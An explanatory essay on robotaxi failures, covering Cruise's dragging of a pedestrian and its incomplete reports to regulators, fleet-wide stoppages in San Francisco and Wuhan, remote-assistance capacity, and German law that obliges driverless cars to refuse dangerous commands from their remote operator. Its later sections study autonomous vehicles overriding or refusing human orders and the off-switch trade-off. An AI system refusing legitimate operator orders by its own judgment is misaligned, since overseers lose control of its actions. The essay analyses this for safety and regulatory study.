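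More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators that day, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise planned to show a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended at the first stop. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but it interviewed only people on Cruise's side. On 1 December, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, ordered Cruise to show why it should not be penalised for incomplete information and misleading public statements. Cruise offered a settlement in January.

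*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a press report that Cruise paid the woman more than $8 million. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

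### "After any collision, stay put"

The obvious fix is to make a car stay where it is after any collision. On 5th Street, this would have prevented the dragging, though the woman would still have been under the car with injuries from two impacts. The software would not have needed to determine which side she was on or where the lane ended. The stopped car would have blocked a lane on a street with a 25 mph limit, but the crash blocked that lane anyway.

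Staying put after a collision can be much more dangerous in other places. Suppose a lorry shunts a robotaxi onto a railway crossing. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 m to stop, so its driver may see the car too late to stop. If the car can still move, it should get off the tracks. A rule that kept it there would endanger everyone in the car and on the train.

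Fire is a less clear-cut example. If the robotaxi itself is burning, its passengers usually need it to stop and unlock its doors, so staying put is right. Staying put is wrong when the fire is next to the car, for instance because the car has run into a burning vehicle, or when the car is blocking the exit of a building that people need to leave.

A car that stays in a motorway lane after a light scrape risks being hit from behind. Cruise recognised a similar risk when it recalled its software again over unexpected braking. It warned in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* that such braking may increase the risk of a rear-end collision with a vehicle following closely. Staying still may not even protect a person trapped under the car, because another impact could push it over them.

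The word "any" is also a problem, because if every knock counted as a collision, anyone could keep a robotaxi stopped in the road by kicking it.

A better rule would compare the danger of moving with the danger of staying still. Let *q* be the probability that somebody is under the car or against it, *D* the extra harm if it moves while they are there, and *S* the expected harm from staying still until someone checks. The car should move only if *qD* is less than *S*. On 5th Street, *S* was small and *D* was very large, so even a slight chance that someone was trapped was a reason to wait. *S* would be much larger if a train were approaching, because waiting could kill several people.

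This comparison alone would not have saved the woman, because the car would have used the same faulty tracking to estimate *q*. It had located her at its side, so it would have treated the space underneath as empty. Koopman's condition reverses that assumption. If a car has hit a person and lost track of them, it should treat *q* as high until a camera or a human shows otherwise.

Staying put then becomes the default, with exceptions for greater dangers. But the car has to detect those dangers too, and the easiest way to identify a railway crossing is from the map, which was wrong about the lane on 5th Street. A false crossing on the map could make a car drive over somebody, just as the false side impact did. Designers could require two independent signs before allowing an exception, such as a crossing on the map and rails in the camera image. That would make a needless move less likely,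 but it would sometimes leave a car on real tracks when its camera is dirty or broken. If a person is trapped under a car on a crossing, both moving and staying could kill them. A remote operator might then help most by calling the railway and asking it to stop the trains.

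## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

The Cruise car drove on without requesting help from a person. Robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, are more hesitant and can request help from a remote assistant, then wait for an answer, when their software can't determine how to proceed. The wait is usually short, but during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many cars requested help at once that some stood in junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

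### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights began to go dark around noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car requested confirmation from an assistant before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant sends advice but does not take control of the car, which then normally proceeds.

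Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Its cars had no notable trouble for the first five hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stayed where they were at dark junctions. Waymo does not explain why the surge came so late, but the sun had just set, and darkness and evening traffic are plausible reasons. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

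Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the blackout area, and the company logged 1,593 "stoppage events" there. The CPUC defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The figure counts stops, an average of nearly two per car, though several news reports gave it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, a little over 60, someone had to come and retrieve the car.

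A few cars in the wrong place delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked crews on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA) in its account of a March 2026 city hearing. At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The surge of requests had also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

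Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* later reported that they had. Waymo did not mention a lost connection in its filing. A car without a connection cannot add a request to a queue, so lost connections do not explain the surge in requests, though they may have delayed some cars. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' own software did not seem to have failed, and he called the episode an "operational management failure".

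The CPUC and California's DMV both said they were looking into the incident, but neither appears to have published a finding on its cause, so the public explanation relies mostly on Waymo's own account. Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) that Waymo refused to say at a CPUC conference on 9 January how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released its count three weeks later, but at the March hearing it still would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

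Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason for the dark signals and reduces their requests for help. It has also added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, which should let Waymo suspend service sooner after a surge than the 55 minutes it took during the outage.

### The Wuhan outage

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had about 400 driverless cars in Wuhan, according to the Hong Kong news report *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026). From 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, the city's traffic police received calls about Apollo Go cars stopped in the road (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). A traffic officer said 100 or more cars had stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.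 That would be about a quarter of the local fleet.

The danger depended on where the car stopped. One passenger's car halted just after a turn, and a message on the screen promised staff within five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, opened the door and walked away. Another passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. He could also open his door, but lorries were passing fast on both sides, and he told reporters he would not have known where to walk. His calls from the back-seat screen kept disconnecting, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. His trip should have taken 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

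The police reported no injuries. Wang (2026) writes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

Police gave a preliminary cause the next morning, a "system failure", and there has been no other official explanation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, states as fact, without giving a source, that the lost link triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made the cars stop where they were. Lu's car eventually moved to the roadside, so it could still drive, which fits this theory. A city transport official promised in April that the findings would be public. In September, Baidu had still not disclosed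 the cause or what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

China's regulators reacted by halting new licences for driverless cars in April. Companies could not add robotaxis, begin new trials or enter new cities, although Baidu's rivals kept their existing services running, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The authorities finished an industry-wide safety review in late June and then resumed issuing licences in some cities. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By early August, people in three Wuhan districts could book Apollo Go cars again, mostly on quieter suburban roads.

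A draft national standard completed in June addresses the suspected fault by requiring the car to handle the situation with its own systems if the connection is unstable or remote help fails.

### Crowds in North Beach and on the Fourth of July

San Francisco had a small version of the same problem in August 2023. The night after the CPUC approved an expansion of paid driverless rides, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise said crowds at a music festival across the city had overloaded the mobile network that its remote staff used to reach the cars. City officials had documented dozens of unexpected stops by driverless cars in the months before the vote, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

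On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks. Waymo's cars were struggling with the traffic and pedestrians before the show began. By the end, dozens had stalled, some of them in traffic lanes, and shuttle buses carrying people home could not get through. The crowd alone was enough to cause this, without a power outage. Tow trucks had to remove several cars that had apparently run out of battery in the jam, according to CoMotion's *The Trump administration’s warning to AV companies*. A robotaxi waiting for instructions still has to power its computers and sensors, so if it waits too long it may be unable to move when they arrive.

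Later that month Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary with the slogan "Prove it before you deploy it." News Anyway lists the four things that he wanted robotaxi companies to demonstrate:

- They can quickly clear disabled cars from traffic lanes.
- They can reroute their cars during an emergency.
- They share live operational data with local agencies.
- Their systems have passed tests with large surges in traffic and demand.

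These tests apply to the company's whole operation, whereas most safety testing measures how a single car drives. Their value would depend on how many stopped cars they involve, because a company that can clear one broken-down car in ten minutes might still be unable to handle 50 in the same evening. Koopman has suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Waymo replied to Lurie that its cars had performed well during other big events, including World Cup matches. The mayor has little legal power over robotaxis even in his own city, so he also backed a bill in Congress that would require companies to perform better in emergencies.

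### The safety record

Waymo has evidence that its cars prevent injuries on ordinary days. It told the March hearing that its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers. Ride AI's *Doctors for AVs* reports that two physicians, Jonathan Slotkin and Eric Topol, published an open letter in May 2026 arguing that the safety data for autonomous vehicles had become too strong to ignore. Baidu reports more than 240 million km of fully driverless travel, which measures experience rather than crash rate.

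The 88% is the company's own figure, and companies report their data so differently that there is no common standard for comparing them (Bomey, 2026, *Future of Mobility*). A good record on city streets also may not carry over to other roads. In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five US areas where it had offered it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

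If the 88% is even roughly right, taking the cars off the road because of a few evenings of stoppages would probably cause more serious injuries than it prevented. But crash statistics don't include a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. They also average over normal conditions, while a stoppage would do the most harm on a day when many people need rescuing at once. Koopman raised this worry with Reuters, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail as *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), saying that a company that gets a blackout wrong should have to prove it can handle an earthquake.

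### Why a hundred stops are worse than one

When one robotaxi stops in a lane, other drivers can go around it, a remote assistant usually answers promptly, and a tow truck is available if the assistant can't help. When a hundred stop, the way around may be blocked, and the assistants and tow trucks are busy. The harm of stopping in place, *S*, which a designer weighs against the harm of driving on, therefore depends on how many other cars have stopped. A car that estimates *S* as if it were the only one stopped will set it too low when many others have stopped too.

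Safety estimates can also go wrong if they assume that each car stops independently of the others. If 800 cars are each stuck 0.1% of the time, independently, then on average fewer than one is stuck at any moment, and the chance of finding ten stuck at once is about one in 70 million. Anyone relying on those figures would see no reason to plan for a hundred stuck cars.

The figures are valid only if failures are independent, which they aren't when they share a cause. In the San Francisco blackout the shared cause was the dark traffic signals, in North Beach it was the mobile network, and in Wuhan it was probably the link to Baidu's central system. The cars also share software, so they tend to respond in the same way. Human drivers make many mistakes in a blackout too, but their mistakes vary, so some keep moving while others hesitate.

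The backup can also fail from the same cause. The blackout made hundreds of cars uncertain, and resolving that uncertainty used up the remote assistants' time.

### A queue of 500 cars

Suppose a company has 500 cars on the road and 10 remote staff, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Each person can answer 120 requests an hour, so together they can answer 1,200. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, and the resulting 500 requests keep only about four of the staff busy on average.

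Once the traffic lights fail, each car sends ten requests an hour, for a total of 5,000. The backlog grows by 3,800 requests an hour, or about 63 a minute.

The backlog stops growing when the cars still moving make only as many requests as the staff can answer, because waiting cars send no new requests. At ten requests an hour each, 120 moving cars make the 1,200 an hour that staff can handle, and the other 380 cars stand still. A typical car drives for six minutes and then waits for 19. About 240 cars are standing after the first six minutes, so most of the fleet may be stationary by the time a manager has confirmed that something is wrong.

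In this example, the staff fall behind once requests exceed 2.4 per car per hour. At three, about 100 cars are stopped at any time. A team that looks half idle every day can therefore be close to failure without anyone noticing.

Waymo told the March hearing that it had about 70 assistants for some 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each, which is close to the example's 50 cars per person. Reports differ on whether 70 is the whole team or the number on duty at one time.

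Real queues can be worse because robotaxis can block each other. Smith noticed this in the December pictures and argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff may need to free particular cars before others, which is hard if the system treats every car separately. An assistant who clears a boxed-in car to proceed has spent 30 seconds on a car that cannot move and may soon need help again.

### More staff, fewer questions or a time limit

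The table roughly compares the remedies using the same example. Its last column assumes that one in every 1,000 confirmations prevents a car from pulling out dangerously.

| Change | Cars standing at any time | Dangerous moves let through per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 0 |
| 20 staff instead of 10 | 260 | 0 |
| About 40 staff | About 40 | 0 |
| Cars stop asking in nine cases out of ten | About 4 | 4 to 5 |
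| Unanswered requests expire after one minute | About 70 | About 3 |

Adding staff looks safest in the table, but a company would have to pay about 40 people on days when four could do the work, or call in the rest after the trouble has started. Waymo says it can add assistants as demand rises, though it would not tell the supervisors how many it had added for surges. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. But extra staff cannot help if the network is down. Under pressure, staff may also start approving requests without checking them properly, and then the zeros in the last column would be wrong.

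Waymo has mainly chosen to have its cars request human help less often. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, supports going further and told CBS News that less human interference would make the cars safer. He may be right about dark traffic signals, which the cars had already driven through thousands of times. But cutting requests is dangerous in the few cases where a car had good reason to make one. The table assumes that requests are cut at random. A good software update would cut the unnecessary ones first, but the company cannot be certain which those are until something goes wrong. Marking a whole region as blacked out also makes every car there depend on the same label, so one wrong label could make them all drive with too little caution at the same time.

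With a time limit, the car would still send its question but would not wait indefinitely for an answer. After a minute without one, it would default to something sensible, such as crossing when the junction is clear or pulling over. This protects against both an overloaded team and a dead network, and is consistent with the Chinese draft standard. It would also address Smith's objection that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

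The drawback is that the car then moves because nobody replied. In the example, about 3,000 requests an hour would expire, all sent because the car's software was uncertain. The default should therefore depend on the reason for the request. At a dark traffic signal, the car could go after a minute. If it may have hit a person, as on 5th Street in 2023, it should never move without explicit permission. Pulling over also has a limit, since a hundred cars looking for kerb space at once will soon fill it.

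None of these changes would help a car that receives an assistant's answer but rejects it. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith said the December jams might have happened because assistants could reach the cars but the cars rejected all of their suggestions.

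## German law on commands a vehicle must refuse

German law requires a driverless car to reject some commands from its remote operator. Parliament added this duty in July 2021, in sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act, which the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes as the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). These sections apply to level 4 vehicles, which may drive without a human driver inside an operating area that the authorities have approved. The operator can order such a car to stop or to make a particular manoeuvre, and the Act treats these two orders differently.

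### Who gives the orders

The Act's remote operator is the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the car and approve manoeuvres for it. The operator does not have to watch the car constantly. According to the government's reasons for the bill, which the Deutscher Bundestag (the federal parliament) printed in 2021, the operator responds when the car sends a request, and may supervise several cars as long as each gets the attention it needs.

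The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), requires the operator to have a degree or technician's qualification in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer and a suitable driving licence. Helpers need only three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, but they must also train every year and pass a practical test with simulated breakdowns.

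The operator must be a human being, not a company. The government wanted to keep a firm's internal organisation from interfering with the operator's duties. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from a digital industry association, asks lawmakers to let companies hold the role too, because this would make larger fleets easier to run. A company could divide a surge of requests like San Francisco's among its staff, but it might be harder to establish afterwards who had decided to release a particular car.

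In 2021 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, asked for an explicit requirement that driverless cars obey police signals, blue lights and sirens. The Act's list of technical requirements does not include this, but the ordinance requires the car to recognise police signals and adapt its speed and path to them. That wording leaves open what the car should do if an officer waves it towards a danger.

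### Deactivation and manoeuvres

Section 1e(2) lists what the car's equipment must be able to do. These are the items that deal with commands and stops:

| Command or event | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| The operator or an occupant deactivates it | Comply at any time, and bring itself to a minimal risk condition |
| The operator prescribes a manoeuvre | Check the manoeuvre; if it would endanger people, refuse it and enter a minimal risk condition |
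| The trip can continue only by breaking traffic law | Enter a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the operator the data needed to judge it |
| The car reaches a system limit or the edge of its operating area, or a fault impairs its driving | Enter a minimal risk condition |
| The radio link breaks, or somebody gains unauthorised access to it | Enter a minimal risk condition |

Under the Act, a car in a minimal risk condition has stopped in the safest possible place and switched on its hazard lamps, to give the greatest possible safety to its occupants, other road users and third parties. This is stricter than SAE's definition, because a stop in an active lane qualifies only if the car could not reach anywhere safer. But the Act does not specify whether "possible" takes account of defects in the driving system, so Smith's distinction between the condition a damaged car can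 reach and the one it should reach also matters in Germany.

A deactivated car keeps driving until it finds a place to stop. In its reasons, the government says that the car should normally stop at the next opportunity rather than brake as hard as it can, depending on the traffic and how serious the fault is. Deactivation is therefore a command to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, and works very differently from an emergency stop button in a factory.

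The operator may deactivate the car at any time, but has a duty to do so only once the car signals that it is necessary. If the car fails to detect its own mistake, there might be nobody in the control room watching it.

The Act distinguishes between manoeuvres the car proposes and manoeuvres the operator prescribes. The government's examples of manoeuvres that need the operator's release include passing a traffic light that is stuck on red and using the oncoming lane to get around a crashed vehicle. The operator may release a proposed manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge it and it does not endanger traffic. When the operator prescribes a manoeuvre, the car must also check whether it is safe.

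That check covers danger to people taking part in traffic and to bystanders. Scratching a parked car would not be a reason to refuse. Unlike the definition of the minimal risk condition, the clause does not mention the car's passengers separately, but they presumably count as people taking part in traffic.

The rule on broken radio links requires cars to do roughly what Baidu's cars are thought to have done in Wuhan. In its reasons for the rule, the government adds that a second link should take over if one fails, so that the car stops only when no adequate connection remains. This protects against a single failed network, but someone who jammed every link could still stop all the cars within range.

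### Two keys to move, one to stop

An order to move takes effect only if both the operator and the car accept it, but either can stop the car. Suppose each wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous manoeuvres and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous manoeuvre in 400 gets past both, but nearly one safe manoeuvre in ten is blocked.

That trade-off is worthwhile if a blocked manoeuvre means waiting a few minutes in a lay-by. In practice, the operator and the car will often be wrong at the same time, because the operator sees the road mainly through the car's own cameras, and a dirty lens can mislead both.

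The distinction between stopping and manoeuvring is also not clear-cut. Jatzkowski notes in *Zum Fahrmanöverbegriff im Kontext automatisierter* that "driving manoeuvre" has no generally accepted definition, and that researchers often use the term for a vehicle's behaviour over a set period. In that sense, "stop here, now" is a manoeuvre, so the car must check the command and may have to refuse it. If the operator deactivates the car instead, it must comply, but it chooses where to stop. On this reading, the Act does not let the operator give a binding order to stop at a particular place.

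That gap could have mattered on 5th Street in San Francisco. An operator who saw the woman under the Cruise car would have wanted it to stay exactly where it was. Deactivating it under the German rule would have sent it to the safest place it could find, and it was already moving towards a place its software had rated as safer. A minimal risk condition is defined to protect third parties too, so dragging someone would clearly breach it, but the car can apply that protection only to people it has detected.

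One of the possible safety measures listed in the ordinance is closer to a real kill switch, though it helps only once emergency crews have arrived after an accident. They should be able to shut down the car's autonomous functions so that it cannot move by itself and responds only to manual controls.

### The level crossing

A car on a railway crossing shows how the clauses work together. Suppose a passenger presses the deactivation button while the car is driving over the tracks. The car must obey, but the tracks are not the safest possible place to stop, so it should stop beyond the crossing and let the passenger out there. The Act gives a better result here than a factory-style emergency stop, which would halt the car on the tracks.

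If a fault stops the car on the tracks but its sensors and steering still work, it should drive slowly off the tracks without waiting for an order. The ordinance requires an emergency driving function for defects, limited to walking pace with the hazard lamps on. At 5 km/h, a 5 m long car standing fully on a 5 m wide crossing needs about five seconds to clear it with 2 m to spare.

The difficult case is a car whose front sensors have failed. It stays on the tracks because it cannot tell whether the road beyond them is clear. The operator sees the warning lights start to flash and orders it forward. By then the train may be only about 20 seconds away and too close to stop.

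The car has to determine whether moving "would" endanger people, but it lacks the information to do so. If its software treats an unknown as a danger, the car must refuse the command and enter a minimal risk condition, which means staying on the rails if it can find no safer place. The operator can still deactivate the car, but that also puts it in a minimal risk condition.

Under the refusal clause, only the danger of the manoeuvre matters, not whether staying put is worse. A lawyer could fill this gap from another item in the same list, which requires the car to avoid and reduce harm and to put human life first. According to the government's reasons, the refusal rule is also meant to serve that duty. On this reading, the car should compare the two dangers and accept the order if a collision with the train is the more likely disaster. But the Act doesn't set the probability below which a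 possible unseen pedestrian is no longer a reason to refuse, so the manufacturer has to choose one.

In its reasons, the government gave a more practical answer for some crossings, saying that the authorities might exclude those without barriers from the approved operating area if a car cannot follow the traffic rules there. This would keep cars away from some of the worst places to stop, though a car can also break down on a crossing with barriers.

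As soon as the car enters a minimal risk condition, the operator must also contact the people inside and take the necessary safety measures. On a crossing, that means telling them to get out and calling the railway, which may save more lives in the last 20 seconds than either command.

### Starting again

German rules would make it harder for a car to move off again as quickly as the Cruise car did. Under the ordinance, a car without conventional controls may leave a minimal risk condition only when the operator initiates the move. The operator must first investigate why the car stopped and whether it needed to, and must record the result.

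But this applies only once the car is in a minimal risk condition, and a car may stop without being in one. A German car that rejected its first stopping place, as the Cruise car did, could classify that stop as part of an unfinished manoeuvre and move on without waiting for the operator.

If a defect caused the stop, the operator has to drive the car manually until it has been properly repaired. At walking pace, the operator may use a remote control while standing outside, no more than 6 m from the car. At higher speeds, someone has to drive from a driver's seat in the car. An operator in a distant control room can therefore investigate the stop but cannot drive the car.

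A stopped car that endangers or obstructs traffic is an exception. It must leave the road immediately, and the operator investigates afterwards using the stored data. The exception lifts both the prior investigation and the requirement for manual driving, which suggests that the car might be allowed to drive away by itself. But the next sentence of the ordinance refers to transporting the car away, which suggests towing. On a motorway or a crossing, waiting for a tow truck could keep the car there half an hour longer. Even if the car may drive itself away, it would still have to check any manoeuvre the operator prescribed, because the exception is in the ordinance and the duty to refuse is in the Act.

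### EU, Swiss and UN rules

In *Automated vehicles*, a preprint about private cars, Kröger and Brettin (2026) compare how several sets of rules deal with a car that has stopped. They find that regulators say a great deal about how a car should reach a minimal risk condition but very little about how it should leave one.

Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer decides whether its safety concept needs a "remote intervention operator". If it does, the car must give the operator a view of its interior and surroundings. The car may leave a minimal risk condition only after its self-check, a human or both confirm that the cause has gone. ISO 23793-1, the standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, is stricter because it always requires a human to be involved in the restart.

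Kröger and Brettin write that the EU leaves the procedure for taking over after a stop to the manufacturer's operating manual. They report no EU counterpart to the German rule that a vehicle must refuse a dangerous manoeuvre. Manufacturers could still program their cars to refuse, but cars from different makers might then respond differently to the same command. Few such cars exist so far. According to a 2026 briefing by the Bundestag's research service, EU type approval for level 4 vehicles covers only small series of up to 1,500.

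The Swiss ordinance resembles the German rules more closely, since the operator checks the manoeuvres the car proposes and accepts one if appropriate. Kröger and Brettin say that if the car cannot move by itself, only "a remote driver present on site" may move it. They presumably mean somebody standing near the car with a hand-held control, as in Germany.

The UN rules behind the German law are mainly about stopping. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic assumed that every vehicle had a driver who could stop it if necessary. In a 2018 resolution, the UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety accepted driverless cars on the condition that a person inside or outside can deactivate them. The German government cites this condition as its reason for the deactivation clause and mentions no UN duty to refuse an order to move. UN bodies were still drafting technical regulations for automated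 vehicles in 2021, so Germany wrote its own requirements to fill part of the gap.

### Robots and guide dogs that disobey

Roboticists had been working on refusal before the German law. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz (2015), in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"*, set out five questions for a robot to ask before it obeys:

- Does it know how to do this?
- Is it physically able to?
- Can it do it now, given its other goals?
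- Does the speaker's role oblige it to obey?
- Would obeying break a rule, such as a rule against causing harm?

The German refusal clause corresponds to the last question. The rule about unauthorised access to the radio link is close to the fourth question, because a hijacker has no authority to give orders.

In one of their demonstrations, a person tells a small robot on a table to walk forward, and it refuses, saying that this is unsafe because it has detected the edge. The robot walks after the person promises to catch it. By contrast, the German Act does not require a car to reconsider a refusal if the operator says that the road is clear, though the operator can prescribe a different manoeuvre.

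Guide dogs are an older model for refusing unsafe commands. Trainers teach them "intelligent disobedience", so a dog normally follows its handler's commands but will not step into the road in front of a car. In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (2021), Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone proposed building a robot that could do a guide dog's job, including this kind of refusal.

The comparison with guide dogs partly supports the asymmetry in German law. A dog that refuses to go forward leaves its handler on the pavement, where waiting is usually safe, and the dog can see the car that its handler cannot. A driverless car with working sensors may also know more than an operator watching delayed video. But a car with broken sensors is more like a guide dog that has gone blind, and it may refuse to move from the middle of the road, where waiting is dangerous.

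### When the car misjudges the danger

A duty to refuse depends on the car judging danger correctly, and operators tend to become involved when the car is already in difficulty. If an operator had told the Cruise car to pull over, a check based on the car's own faulty tracking would have approved the order. A car could also make the opposite error and refuse an order to move off a crossing because it mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian.

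Supporters of the rule can reply that the car has to judge danger anyway. The operator does not steer, so the car must avoid people by itself during every released manoeuvre. If it cannot tell whether a short drive to the kerb would hurt someone, it should not make that drive. This argument is convincing when a car in working order meets an unusual situation, such as a traffic light stuck on red. It is weaker when the car has a fault, because its record in normal driving is poor evidence of what it can detect with a cracked lidar.

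They can also argue that a mistaken refusal ends in a stop, which is usually less harmful than a mistaken manoeuvre. Whether the stop is less harmful depends on where the car is, as the crossing shows, and on how many other cars are refusing at the same time.

One improvement would be to let the operator overrule a refusal by confirming a specific fact that the car cannot check. A trackside camera, for example, might show that the road beyond the crossing is empty. The operator would then supply information as well as an order, like the person who promised to catch the robot. The risk is that a hurried operator, or an intruder with the right password, could send a car into somebody it had correctly detected. The off-switch game, a formal model of obedience, covers the same trade-off for orders to stop.

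Regulators could learn how often each mistake happens by counting refusals. The Act requires the car's owner to store the commands and information sent to the car, and the number and times of released manoeuvres. It does not list refusals as a separate item, so an investigator would have to reconstruct them from other records.

### Two unacceptable options

The Act is based on the assumption that a car which refuses a dangerous order has a better option. Kröger and Brettin looked for situations where it has none. They began by listing nearly 30 reasons an automated car might stop, in three groups. The first covers failures and disturbances within the car's operational design domain, such as a crash, a broken sensor, a lost radio link or sudden ice. The second covers the limits of that domain, for example when the sensors no longer provide reliable information. The third covers things the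 designers did not expect or allow for, including misbehaving passengers.

They then chose five of the reasons and drew a "scenario tree" for each. Each tree starts with the cause of the stop and branches at yes-or-no questions, such as whether a backup is working, until every branch reaches an outcome. The only tree they published starts with a failure of the car's internal power supply.

In most scenarios the car could start and complete a minimal risk manoeuvre. In a few it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits, so the researchers asked whether somebody should monitor such cars continuously. Many branches ended with the car returning to traffic temporarily, sometimes with a partly defective driving system, because staying where it was seemed riskier.

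A car that has stopped in a motorway lane is the clearest example. The operator would like to move it to the hard shoulder, but the connection could drop halfway and leave it in a worse position, or a fault could make it swerve into the next lane. Drivers who have got used to the stationary car may be confused when it starts to move. Even a repaired car on the hard shoulder may be safer staying there than accelerating from a standstill into fast traffic.

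Sometimes an operator must either leave the car where it is or order a manoeuvre that could seriously hurt someone, and both options carry more risk than the designers would have accepted in advance. Germany's refusal clause may rule out the second option, because the car must reject a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the operator has correctly judged it to be less dangerous than staying put.

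Kröger and Brettin suggest deciding before the trip begins where the car may drive itself. It should not do so on any stretch of road where a minimal risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable place, even if it normally could. The German idea of excluding some level crossings follows the same logic. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude many roads, including almost any motorway without a hard shoulder. Kröger and Brettin also suggest letting a damaged car drive a little further to a better place, which requires more of its remaining sensors.

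The evidence for all this is thin. The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight knowledgeable participants, and no probabilities are attached to the branches, so they show that an operator could face two bad options but not how often. The researchers themselves call the risk levels in the motorway examples illustrative, and better data could change their order. The study also leaves out further problems that a fleet operator would have, such as several cars needing to stop on a hard shoulder with room for only one.

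The operator's legal position is also uncertain. Kröger and Brettin warn that having to choose between two unacceptable risks could cause legal problems. Under the German bill, an owner who delegates the operator's job would normally be liable for that person's mistakes and would have to insure them. That helps compensate a victim but gives the operator no guidance on which risk to take.

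## Who on the street may stop or move a robotaxi

The German rules cover an operator who has trained on the car and works for its owner. A police officer or paramedic who finds a robotaxi in the way may never have handled one and may need it moved within seconds. Since 1 July 2026, California's rules for this situation have given emergency crews a fast way to contact the company, but they let the company decide whether to build in an override that crews can operate themselves.

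### Cars in the way of ambulances

In March 2026, a Waymo car stopped in the road near a shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. Three people died in the shooting and 14 went to hospital. The car, which had not hit anything, stayed there until first responders steered it away by hand.

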